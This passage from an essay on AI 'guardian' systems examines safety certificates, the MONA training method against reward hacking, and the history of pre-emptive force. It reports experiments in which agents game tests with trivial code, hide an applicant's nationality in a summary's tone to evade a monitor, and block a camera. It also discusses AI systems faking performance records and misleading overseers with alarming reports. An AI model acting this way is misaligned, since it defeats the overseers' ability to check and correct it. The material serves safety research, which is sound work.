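The planning that the fourth premise calls for still happens, but the designers do it before they switch the guardian on. In one method that Ames and colleagues describe, the designers choose an emergency manoeuvre, such as full braking, and calculate the system's entire future path if it performed the manoeuvre from now on. The value of h is the smallest safety margin anywhere on that path. For the car, v²/2a compresses this calculation into one expression.

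Few systems are so simple. *Comparison Theorem for Viability Kernels via Conic Preorders* (2020) notes that computing a kernel is generally not easy, and the difficulty grows quickly with the number of quantities. If 10 quantities describe a system and each can take 100 values, there are 10²⁰ combinations to examine. A model of the world's AI projects might need thousands of quantities. Designers could approximate the kernel, but an opponent would look for places where the approximation is wrong.

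Having the designers do the planning still has advantages. People can take years over the calculation, publish it and let others look for mistakes, as So, Clark and Fan did. Yudkowsky's argument that people can't check a superhuman plan is weaker here, because they would be checking a fixed rule rather than a new plan every day. A guardian that only applies the finished rule also has no long-range project that a shutdown would interrupt.

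The weakness of a finished rule is that it covers only the moves its designers thought of. Suppose the company discovers how to train its system on millions of home computers and no longer needs to order chips. The total on the guardian's books stays below the cap, so the certificate is still satisfied, but satisfying it no longer ensures safety. Somebody has to notice this, model the new method and calculate a new limit. People may need months to do that, and the rival could finish first. The guardian could do it instead, but it would have to forecast years ahead. That would not in itself give it new aims, but it would then be setting the limits on its own power to intervene.

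## Short-sighted agents guided by someone else's foresight

A person who keeps judging new situations might notice when a rival's new methods make a fixed rule useless, and a guardian could act on that judgement without planning anything itself. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this division of labour into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

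### Approval in place of planning

MONA is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an AI system earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. The researchers worry most about hacks that take several steps, at least two of which are necessary but not enough alone. These hacks resemble the power cut, except that the AI system itself arranges the harmless-looking steps.

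MONA removes the later rewards from the sum that ordinary reinforcement learning maximises and puts an overseer's opinion in their place. In state s, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

I(s, a) + A(s, a)

where I is the immediate reward and A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Filan (2025), who interviewed one of the researchers for a podcast, describes this as optimising actions against a human's sense of whether they are generally good.

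In the chip example, the rival places its last order in month 15 and takes over in month 24. Suppose a guardian trained with MONA has three options that month, with these invented rewards:

| Action in month 15 | Immediate reward | Approval if the overseer foresees the takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| let the order through | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| block the order | −10 | +50 | +40 |
| start building a power station | −5 | 0 | −5 |

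The guardian blocks the order nine months before the harm, although it gives no weight to anything after month 15. It also leaves the power station alone, because the overseer sees no reason for the guardian to have one. Unlike a discount factor, an overseer can tell these two cases apart.

In a blog post about MONA, Farquhar and colleagues distinguish between foresight that comes from the reward and foresight that comes from optimisation. A long-horizon agent discovers for itself which early moves help later, and people may not understand why they help. A MONA agent learns only the early moves that somebody predicted would be useful. It may still carry them out faster than a person could, or suggest new ones and explain them.

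### What the agent has a reason to control

The paper's main theorem states which parts of the world the agent has an incentive to control. The researchers say the agent has an incentive to control something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. To find these incentives, they draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and look for paths from the agent's action, through that thing, to something the agent is scored on.

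For an ordinary agent, such paths run through every later state and reward, while for a MONA agent they run only through the action's immediate result, the immediate reward and the present approval. Later states affect later rewards, but those rewards don't count towards the score for this action.

So training gives the guardian no incentive to weaken next month's overseer or prepare for a shutdown next year, but it does give the guardian an incentive to mislead the overseer today. If frightening reports about a company make the overseer more likely to approve of blocking its orders, the guardian may learn to write frightening reports. The theorem doesn't rule this out, and such misleading reports could expand the range of a guardian's actions even when its horizon is a single step.

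The theorem also assumes that approval doesn't depend on what happens later. If the overseer waits to see how an action turns out before scoring it, the missing arrows return, and the agent has a reason to influence the outcome.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In two of them, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) did a two-step task. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training let the second reward influence what the model learned to do in the first step.

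In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. It earned one reward for correct tests, even if they covered the problem poorly, and another for code that passed them. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. Asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training than the ordinary agent but did better on good tests the researchers had held back. The result held on average over ten runs of each method.

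In the loan task, the model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers invented data in which the applicant's nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's finances only 70 per cent of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that used only the finances could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

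The ordinary agent scored higher than that while almost never mentioning nationality. It had learned to hide the nationality in its tone. For a Welsh teacher it described the finances favourably, and for an English teacher with identical finances it stressed how little money was left over. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and the swap did not affect its score.

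The ordinary agent used the hidden code even in one run where the researchers had accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The monitor was therefore not the reason for the hiding, and a guardian's operators couldn't assume that an agent would reason openly just because nobody punished it for doing so.

The last setting was a 4 by 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but an agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both. In this setting, the researchers could vary how far ahead the agent optimised. An agent with a one-step horizon and good approval delivered a single box, as intended, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera.

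In the released data, an ordinary neural-network agent hacked in 91.5 per cent of cases, while a MONA agent hacked in none and did what the designers intended 99.9 per cent of the time. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked these data without repeating the full training.

These results are clean, but the researchers designed the settings to bring out hacking. For instance, they told the language model that it was a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. In another setting, where two agents bid in auctions, ordinary training never settled on the collusion the researchers expected, so MONA had nothing to prevent. The experiments show that the method can work when a hack takes several steps and the overseer's advice is reasonable, but none of them involved an opponent, which a guardian would have.

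### Bad advice and advice from results

A guardian's overseer will often be wrong about the future. The researchers simulated this in the camera game by adding random errors to the overseer's estimates. As the errors grew, the one-step agent failed at its task more often, and agents needed a longer horizon to make up for the bad advice. Even with large errors, the agent did well without hacking at some horizon. But very noisy approval was worse at preventing hacks than no approval, so an overseer who has no idea what will happen may do better to give no advice.

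The researchers also made the hack harder by requiring two or three boxes to block the camera, which let the agent have a longer horizon before it began to cheat. This relationship could help in choosing a safe horizon, but nobody knows how many steps the shortest dangerous plan takes in the real world.

A slightly longer horizon doesn't always help, either. In a small example in the paper's appendix, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead loses 91. The path that looks best after two steps leads to a bad outcome on the third, and the one-step agent avoids it by luck.

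Using results to improve the overseer's advice can bring the hacking back, so approval has to depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer beforehand. In another version of the loan task, the researchers scored each summary by the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the copy, although it was still optimising only one step.

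The same problem can arise less directly if the overseer asks a better forecaster for help. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a prediction market, in which traders bet on what will happen. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve of the summary without learning why it would score well. A guardian's overseer could make this mistake by asking forecasters how many disease outbreaks the health service will report next year, because the most effective way to lower that number may be to break the reporting system.

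Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the perfect overseer in the camera game with a learned one. He trained two simple statistical models, one to predict the intended behaviour and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In his best run, the agent never hacked, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9 per cent of the time. His training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals and mostly used a single random seed. As he points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so it isn't clear whether the learned overseer prevented hacking or just taught the agent very little.

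### The blindness moves to the overseer

If the overseer doesn't foresee the month-24 takeover, the approval for blocking the month-15 order is zero. The guardian then compares −10 with 0 and lets the order through. MONA therefore satisfies the lead-time condition only if the overseer does. In the chip example, the overseer has to see at least nine months ahead and connect the purchases of twelve subsidiaries. For a new virus, the overseer has to recognise that it is dangerous.

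The overseer's job is easier than planning, though. Farquhar and colleagues describe a strict version in which the overseer approves only steps that would help with a plan the overseer could carry out personally. In a looser version, which they expect to be accurate more often, the overseer only has to judge whether a proposed step looks useful. A health official who would never have thought of testing sewage for unknown viruses might see the point as soon as someone suggested it.

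The drawback is that the agent won't learn moves whose value its overseers can't see. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game at first looked like a blunder to top players. The MONA paper says that its method would be unlikely to find such a move. A rival trained in the ordinary way might find several, and the guardian could answer only with moves that made sense to its overseers. Yudkowsky worries that people can't check a superhuman plan. They could check the guardian's plans, but those plans may not be good enough to win.

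MONA is also a training method, so the overseers' foresight goes into the guardian before it starts work. This gives them time to research a single kind of action for months before judging it. But a guardian trained in 2027 would keep acting on what its overseers expected in 2027. To change that, they would have to train it again, much as designers have to recalculate a safety certificate when a rival changes its methods. Unlike a formula, a trained agent might apply what it has learned to a slightly new case, but nobody could count on it to do so.

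The researchers add that each step must be too small to do unacceptable harm, because MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. A programming agent could cheat this way by writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. If a guardian can close every laboratory in a country with one command, its steps are already too large, however short its horizon is. The designers would have to split the command into smaller ones and get approval for each, which would slow the guardian down in an emergency.

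### How far ahead it pays to look

Whether this arrangement can protect anyone depends on how much better a long-term planner can foresee events than people with good short-term tools. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that the difference would be modest. They say the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and people assisted by short-term AI systems. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers.

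Barak and Edelman argue that AI could take control from humanity only if somebody builds powerful systems with long-term goals and those systems are the only powerful ones in several important fields. If there were other powerful systems in those fields, people could use them to defend themselves. Barak and Edelman doubt the second condition, mainly because the distant future is hard to predict. Weather forecasters with enormous computers do far better than simple rules for some days ahead, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until a simple average does just as well. Barak and Edelman think business and politics work in much the same way.

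A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose small errors in a forecaster's picture of the world double every month until the forecast is worthless. A forecaster whose picture is a thousand times more accurate can see only about ten months further, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Ten months is very little when planning a century ahead, but it is longer than the nine months a chip order takes, so even this limited advantage could decide the contest in the chip example.

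Barak and Edelman also use figures on Swedish men who took intelligence tests for the army. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and members of parliament about 0.7, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. If intelligence helped most with long-range decisions, they argue, the executives should have scored highest. This is weak evidence. In the same data, the heads of large firms scored higher than the heads of small ones, which suggests that intelligence does help with the job. Differences among Swedish men are also a poor guide to a machine whose intelligence is far outside the human range.

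Barak and Edelman also argue that it is hard to train agents on long tasks. If each action has some chance of leading to a dead end, an agent that is rewarded only after many actions will rarely get a reward to learn from. With a 1 per cent chance at each step, it finishes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. Part of this argument is out of date. They wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, and AI systems have since learned to finish much longer tasks, especially in programming. But unlike running a country for ten years, writing software to a specification still counts as short-term work in their sense, because somebody can test the result when it is done.

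Critics of the essay answered that some things stay predictable. One pointed out that wealth and technology have long grown along fairly steady trends, so a planner can work back from these slow trends to what it should do this week. Barak replied that simple methods capture such trends well enough and that the rest is mostly noise.

A rival's stock of chips grows slowly, so an overseer with a list of orders can project it nine months ahead without special skill. But the rival doesn't need a detailed forecast either. More chips, money and allies will help it in almost any future, so it can benefit from a long-term goal even if it can't predict the distant future clearly. A reader of the essay also noted that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that works, while Barak and Edelman have to show that none would.

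The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, advises forecasters to skip questions that simple rules can answer and questions that nobody can answer, and to work on those in between. Chip deliveries are fairly easy to forecast, while it is nearly impossible to predict which laboratory will discover a training method that makes chips unnecessary. Tetlock's advice doesn't establish how many years ahead anyone can usefully forecast pathogens or AI projects, so designers shouldn't assume that overseers can foresee threats any particular number of years ahead.

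### Short-term training and long-term goals

Christiano thought Barak and Edelman had overlooked two ways in which a system trained on short tasks could still end up with long-term goals.

A company might train an AI to write software and reward it for how the software performs in its first hour. The AI may learn to fake the performance records. Months later, the company discovers this, labels the fakes as bad behaviour and retrains the AI. The AI may then learn to stop faking, or to fake only in ways that nobody will discover later, which requires goals that extend months ahead. Even without retraining, if 95 per cent of a company's systems have short-term goals and get caught, while 5 per cent have long-term goals and behave well for now, the company will discard those with short-term goals and keep the rest. Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40 per cent chance that this kind of tampering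 would become a significant problem under roughly the methods of the time. One of the essay's authors replied that companies would notice the damage and have good reason to avoid training their systems this way.

MONA prevents this process from starting, because it gives no reward for how the software actually performs. But the overseers could still start it later. If they learned in 2029 that the guardian had misled them in 2027, they would want to train it not to do so again, using a lesson drawn from an outcome. They could use that lesson to improve their general understanding of what to approve, but that would be hard to separate from rewarding results.

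Christiano's other route is more speculative. An AI that happens to acquire any long-term goal during training has a reason to score well, because a bad score would lead the training to change its goal. Far more long-term goals than short-term ones therefore produce good scores, so training that rewards good scores could favour long-term goals by accident. He saw perhaps a 25 per cent chance that this would become serious soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes. A co-author of the paper replied that it would have to happen in nearly every system to make long-term AI the only powerful kind. Christiano agreed that occasional failures would be much better than constant ones, but said that people might be unable to tell which systems had failed.

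MONA offers little protection here, because its theorem describes the incentives that training creates, and an agent might have acquired its goals some other way. Farquhar and colleagues say there are no guarantees, and mention an agent that reasons about its own situation and takes a single step that commits its future selves to a plan. A guardian with the power to sign contracts or install software could quickly take such a step.

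Giving short-term systems the right orders is also difficult. One critic asked what people defending their computers against a long-term AI would tell their short-term systems to do, since "prevent hacking" is hard to define. Barak answered that hacking is fairly well specified, because experts catalogue security flaws and anyone can check whether an attack works. The critic replied that a proof that software is secure fails if the attacker exploits the hardware, and asked how anyone would verify that biological defences were foolproof. MONA has an advantage in this kind of conflict because an overseer who gives approval doesn't need a definition. But the overseer must still recognise a good defensive step when an opponent is trying to make bad ones look good.

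### Whether the pair is a long-range planner

In one respect, a short-sighted agent and a far-sighted overseer together form the planner that the designers wanted to avoid. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true long-term value of the situation each action leads to, assuming the best possible choices afterwards, then a MONA agent behaves exactly like an optimal agent with a full horizon. The agent still maximises only its present score, but that score already includes the long-term value of its action.

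In the story of the laboratories, a perfect overseer who judged actions only by the chance of a catastrophe over 200 years would approve of reading private messages, building power stations and preventing the vote in parliament. The guardian would therefore take the same steps as before. Replacing the human overseer with a forecasting machine that has no goals, such as Bengio's Scientist AI, wouldn't help if approval depended only on the machine's estimate of the risk. Even an honest forecast would show that the vote raised the risk, so the guardian would still prevent it.

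Human overseers can consider things other than the risk. They can judge, for example, that preventing a vote is unacceptable whatever its effect on the risk, and they don't have to list in advance every other act they would reject. The short-sighted guardian then has no reason of its own to look for a way around their refusal next month, whereas an ordinary planner has such a reason as long as its goal is unmet.

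So the fourth premise of the dilemma is true of the guardian and the committee together, but not of the guardian alone. Something has to care about month 24, but it can be a committee of people whose other values limit what they will approve. Together, the committee and the guardian can persist against every obstacle the rival creates without resisting a change of aim. If a parliament appointed a new committee, a guardian that had learned only what its training rewarded would have no reason to resist it, unless the old committee had approved of resistance.

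## The price of acting early: false alarms and a wider mandate

Foresight will sometimes be wrong, whether it comes from an overseer or from the guardian itself, and the guardian will then stop someone who was doing no harm. Some of the pressure to widen a guardian's activity comes from the statistics of rare dangers and would exist whatever the guardian's motives. Long-range planning, the cause of mission creep in the dilemma's fifth premise, is therefore not the only source of that pressure.

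### Fifty-three innocent projects for every dangerous one

Suppose a guardian checks 100,000 projects, of which 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. An early test catches 95 per cent of the dangerous projects but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the innocent ones. A test run when the projects are further along catches the same share but wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the innocent ones.

| | Early test | Later test |
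|---|---|---|
| Dangerous projects flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Innocent projects flagged | 4,995 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 1.9% | 49% |

If the guardian shuts down everything it flags, the early test will close about 53 innocent projects for each dangerous one, and the later test about one. Ruining 53 companies might be acceptable to prevent a plague, but not to prevent a factory fire. Repeating the early test each month flags even more innocent projects. If its errors are independent from month to month, 46 per cent of innocent projects will set it off at least once in a year.

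Waiting for the later test uses up lead time, which in the chip example runs out in month 15.

One compromise is to let an early alarm trigger only a small, reversible step, such as holding an order for a month while somebody checks the project. If the check is as good as the later test and makes independent mistakes, about 95 per cent of the projects that fail both will be dangerous. But this works only if a good check is possible that early. Otherwise the guardian needs better information to be accurate, which it might get by reading the company's messages or putting sensors in its buildings. So if people criticise the guardian for false alarms, it can reasonably ask for more surveillance.

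### Pre-emption and prevention

States face a similar choice in deciding how early to use force. Steinberg, O'Hanlon and Rice (2002), in *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption*, define pre-emption as using force in anticipation of an imminent attack. Prevention means using force without evidence of an imminent attack, to keep a serious threat from growing. Bombing aircraft while they refuel for a raid would be pre-emption, while bombing a factory that might build such aircraft in five years would be prevention. Pre-emption has long been accepted under international law, but prevention is much less accepted.

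Lawyers usually trace the distinction to the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that had been carrying arms and supplies to rebels against the Canadian government. On the night of 29 December 1837, Canadian militia crossed the Niagara River and burned it. One American probably died, and the dispute lasted for years and nearly caused a war. In 1842 the American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, and the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, agreed on the law, though they still disagreed about the facts. A state that used force in this way had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

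The Caroline incident itself fits this use badly. In a history reviewed by Waxman (2018) in *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense*, the law professor Craig Forcese points out that the rebels had already occupied Canadian territory and shelled the mainland weeks before the raid. The militia were answering an attack already under way. Green, in *Docking the Caroline*, reports that a number of scholars now question whether the incident has much bearing on modern law.

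As a guardian's mandate, Webster's formula would rule out nearly every false alarm, but also nearly every intervention that needs preparation. The philosopher Michael Walzer proposed a looser standard in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He would let a state strike first if its opponent clearly intends harm, is actively preparing it, and waiting would greatly increase the danger. The first two conditions protect people who are merely becoming powerful. A company that buys chips every month may not have decided what to do with them, and it seems unfair to punish it for a decision it hasn't made.

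### Stretching the word "imminent"

The American government widened its own mandate after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of the White House's 2002 National Security Strategy, says the United States "must adapt the concept of imminent threat". Lawyers had usually looked for visible preparations, such as armies massing at a border, but the strategy argued that terrorists and "rogue states" would rely on weapons they could hide and use without warning. It also argued that the greater the threat, the stronger the case for acting early, even if nobody knew when or where the attack would come. The Heritage Foundation's *The New National Security Strategy* defended this as legitimate self-defence.

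This is the lead-time condition again, applied to an attacker who gives no visible warning. Steinberg and colleagues accepted the argument for known terrorist groups, whose past acts and public statements could substitute for evidence of a particular plot. They objected to making it a general doctrine because that would prompt hostile governments to hide anything the United States might bomb and give other countries an excuse to strike first. India had nearly attacked Pakistan that spring, and its finance minister had welcomed the new American emphasis. They also thought that even brutal rulers could often be deterred, because they value their power and their lives.

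In 2004, a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General accepted that states could defend themselves against an imminent attack, but said that anyone with good arguments and evidence for preventive action should take them to the Security Council, according to ASIL's *International Law and the Report of the High-Level U.N. Panel*. The press report *U.N. Panel Rejects Bush Stance on Military Action* says the panel thought that, in a world full of apparent threats, letting each state act alone was too dangerous to the global order. Gareth Evans, who sat on the panel, wrote in *When is it right to fight?* that if a threat is not imminent, the country that wants to act is in effect the only judge of whether it exists. Under the panel's approach, however, any permanent member of the Council can veto action against a real threat.

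The next administration, led by the other party, broadened the meaning of "imminent" further. The Department of Justice's white paper *Lawfulness of a Lethal Operation Directed Against a U.S. Citizen* (2011), which became public in February 2013, considers when the government may kill an American abroad who is a senior operational leader of al-Qaeda. A high-level official must have decided that the person poses an imminent threat, capture must be infeasible, and the operation must obey the laws of war. But the paper's definition of "imminent" does not require clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future.

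The Department of Justice argues that if the government had to wait until a plot was fully prepared, the plotters might disappear first, and there might be only a short period in which a strike would succeed without killing many civilians. Officials also can't assume they know of every plot. The Department therefore concludes that an official may count a leader who continually plans attacks as an imminent threat. The case is stronger if the leader was recently involved in threatening activities and there is no evidence that he has given them up.

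Dixon Osburn of the American campaign group Human Rights First responded that this concept of an imminent threat seemed to require "neither imminence nor a specific threat". The Los Angeles Times' *Memo gives U.S. broad powers to kill Al Qaeda targets* (2013) noted that the memo went beyond what the president and his advisers had said publicly, and that Congress had reacted quietly.

A strict reading of "imminent" would protect very few people from plotters who hide until the last moment. But under the white paper's reading, the word hardly limits timing, although the other conditions still restrict whom the government may kill. A guardian with orders to act only on "imminent" harm could widen its mandate the same way, by reinterpreting the word without anyone changing its orders. A numerical rule such as "six months and 5 per cent" would be harder to stretch, though the guardian would still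 be estimating the 5 per cent.

Thomas Oakley, a retired American military lawyer, makes a recent argument for a wider reading in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026). He says the *Caroline* formula is a test of necessity that people misread as a test of imminence. He would allow force only if there is an armed attack, the threat of one, or something equivalent; if alternatives have failed or are impractical; and if competent intelligence indicates that force is needed now. Under this test, an attack need not be close if the chance to stop it is about to disappear, for instance because an opponent will soon be too strong to strike. He adds that a state owes the public a full account of its evidence. His conditions demand more than a bare claim of danger, but the state that wants to act is still the first to judge whether they are met.

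### What happened when states acted early

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor in Iraq that had not yet started up. Many governments condemned the strike. Its defenders say it kept Saddam Hussein from having a nuclear bomb when he invaded Kuwait nine years later. In 2011 the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, working from new Iraqi sources, found that the strike pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route but also led it to start a secret weapons programme where none had existed. A decade after the strike, she found, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. If she is right, the strike shifted the danger from a reactor that inspectors could monitor to a programme hidden from them.

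The 2003 invasion of Iraq looks more like a false alarm. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) records that nobody found an active nuclear weapons programme or any stockpiles of biological or chemical weapons. Yet the suspicion had some basis, since Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had obstructed inspectors. Three months before the invasion, even Steinberg and colleagues, who disliked the doctrine, saw a good case for not letting Hussein acquire nuclear weapons.

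The American Interest predicted that it would be almost impossible to win agreement for another preventive war. In June 2025, without much international agreement, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites, and the United States bombed three of the nuclear sites. In the following weeks, American estimates of the delay to Iran's programme ranged from a few months to about two years. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer verify where its highly enriched uranium was. One would expect that reaction, given the warning about hidden assets. The estimates of delay don't measure how the strikes affected Iran's long-run chances of getting a bomb, which is harder to judge.

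None of these cases can show what would have happened without intervention. If a state strikes a project and no disaster follows, the project may have been harmless or the strike may have worked. A guardian would have the same trouble judging its own record. If it shut down every project it flagged, it could not confirm that its false-alarm rate was 5 per cent, because no one would learn which projects were harmless. To find out, it would have to let some of them continue under close watch, and one of those might be dangerous.

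The American cases show that a written limit on timing comes under pressure when a threat's lead time is longer than the limit, even if everyone involved gives sensible reasons. An AI guardian's operators would feel that pressure too, since it comes from the threat. It is less clear that the AI would give in. Officials fear being blamed for an attack they failed to prevent more than for an unnecessary strike, but designers might train a guardian to weigh these mistakes differently. A machine might also keep to a numerical limit more faithfully than a government lawyer keeps to one described in words. However, a sufficiently powerful guardian might have no equal to answer to, whereas the United States had to deal with voters, newspapers, allies and rivals.

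The sample is also skewed, because people write more about agencies that stretched their mandates than about agencies that kept to them. Some widening is legitimate too, as when states agreed in the 1990s to give nuclear inspectors more access. The cases still make the fifth premise more plausible, but they are evidence about governments, and they don't show that long-range planning in particular caused the mandates to widen.

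### The case for watching everyone

Bostrom makes the case for a very wide mandate in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. This turned out to be physically impossible, but nobody knew that beforehand.

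His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual, nothing reliably makes states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as 15 per cent of the world's people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

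If mass destruction became that easy, threats of punishment would not stop people who don't mind dying, and nobody could confiscate all the world's glass. Bostrom concludes that states would have to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask for an explanation or send the police. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. A cruder policy would be to lock up anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, had more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He thinks the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter once a few great cities had been destroyed.

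That ratio of innocent people to plotters is about twice the early test's ratio of innocent projects to dangerous ones. But even a hundred to one is hard to achieve when plotters are so rare. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out such an attack. At exactly one in a million, a world of 8 billion people would have 8,000 plotters. The later test would flag 7,600 of them along with about 8 million other people, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be true. To flag only a hundred innocent people per plotter, the test would have to wrongly flag fewer than one person in 10,000. The Panopticon copes with false alarms better than mass detention does because officers start by questioning the people it flags, but they would still have 8 million people to question each time the system screened the world.

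Bostrom thinks the system may have to exist before anyone needs it. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how to kill millions with it. The warning could come only hours or days ahead, while building the system would take years. States could build it and leave it mostly unused, but he admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands. As one safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before it can operate. He also argues that starting a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one from being rushed through in a panic.

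His proposal shows that a guardian can do without a mandate over the distant future if it has enormous powers in the present. If it sees everything, it can wait to act until somebody starts assembling a weapon, but a short horizon doesn't restrain such powers.

In 2008, the economist Bryan Caplan raised a serious objection to the political side of such plans in a chapter called "The Totalitarian Threat". He argued that totalitarian governments are less stable when their people can compare them with freer countries, so a totalitarian world government might last far longer than earlier totalitarian governments did. Bostrom himself acknowledges that surveillance could help despots survive rebellions, and that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that would show people a better system. He says these concerns may be weighty but gives no overall verdict.

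Bostrom says his argument supports suppressing only actions that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. That would be a sensible limit on a guardian's mandate, but there would be a financial incentive to exceed it. Bostrom expects the Panopticon to save money because it would also nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes. Once the cameras are running, using them against burglars costs almost nothing extra, and few voters would object to the first such use.

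### Bans and clean air

To enforce a standing ban, the guardian only has to check whether somebody is doing the forbidden thing, without forecasting where any particular project will lead. Bostrom suggests several such restrictions as partial protection. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own machines. He would also discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, since slightly cheaper nuclear power doesn't seem worth making it easier to build a bomb.

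A ban stops every project in the class, including the harmless ones. If 1 project in 1,000 is dangerous, a ban stops 999 innocent projects for each dangerous one, far more than the early test's 53. A ban therefore makes sense when the forbidden work has little value or people can get most of its benefits another way. Mirror bacteria meet that condition, and DNA machines partly do, since researchers would still get their DNA and would mainly lose some convenience and confidentiality. People would lose far more from a ban on training large AI systems. Bans can also stop research that would have led to a defence, and they are hard to enforce when the ingredients are everywhere. In the story of the easy bomb, Bostrom imagines police raiding homes to find hidden glass. A ban also requires someone to recognise the dangerous class beforehand.

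Bostrom mentions better air filters among the technologies that are mainly protective. A filter catches particles without anyone having to know which germ they carry. Suppose ventilation replaces the air in a room twice an hour, and new filters clean the equivalent of four more roomfuls an hour. If the air mixes well and nothing else removes the germ, its level falls to a third. A disease that each patient would otherwise pass to three people, entirely through shared indoor air, would then reach about one person per patient and stop growing. Real diseases also spread at close range, so the benefit would be smaller. Respirators add portable protection. An N95 mask stops at least 95 per cent of particles in standard tests, although a loose fit lets in many more.

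These defences require no surveillance or accusations. They also reduce ordinary colds and influenza, so the money isn't wasted if no engineered plague arrives. If they slow an epidemic from doubling every three days to doubling every six, everybody has twice as long to respond, and the guardian can wait for a more accurate test.

Owners have to install air filters in schools, offices and trains years before an attack, then pay for electricity and replacement filters. Governments have to store masks and replace them as they age, and people have to be willing to wear them. Filters do nothing against a germ that spreads through water or insects, and they would not remove mirror bacteria from soil. No comparable defence exists against a rival AI, although manual controls at power stations would limit some kinds of damage. Bostrom also warns that attackers may have a permanent advantage with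 some technologies. A guardian that considers only the coming week would never order filters, so people would have to make the investment themselves.

### Who may widen the mandate

The designers could also let the guardian warn of any danger it foresees but allow only people to extend its power to act. It would then need to forecast further ahead than its mandate allows it to act.

This rule causes delay. Suppose the guardian must act nine months before a harm to prevent it, but may act only on harm expected within six months, and a parliament needs four months to consider an extension. The guardian must then give its warning at least 9 + 4 = 13 months before the harm. Bostrom notes that international agreements can take decades, so a body representing many countries might need far longer. The rule works against a danger that arrives within days only if some official has emergency powers.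 A reasonable model is the proposed AI treaty under which emergency limits lapse after thirty days unless a council approves them, because the guardian's mandate would then narrow again if nobody acted.

A larger weakness is that requiring a human decision would not have prevented the 2002 strategy or the white paper. People wrote both, and the officials who widened the power belonged to the same branch of government that used it. The Department of Justice even argued that no court should examine these questions, since judges would have to supervise predictions about when and how to use force. A guardian would need somebody outside the organisation that runs it to examine those same kinds of predictions.

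They would also need evidence from a source independent of the guardian, since the guardian could win a wider mandate with frightening reports. The parliament would need its own inspectors, with enough access and expertise to disagree with the guardian, and their work would add to the thirteen months.
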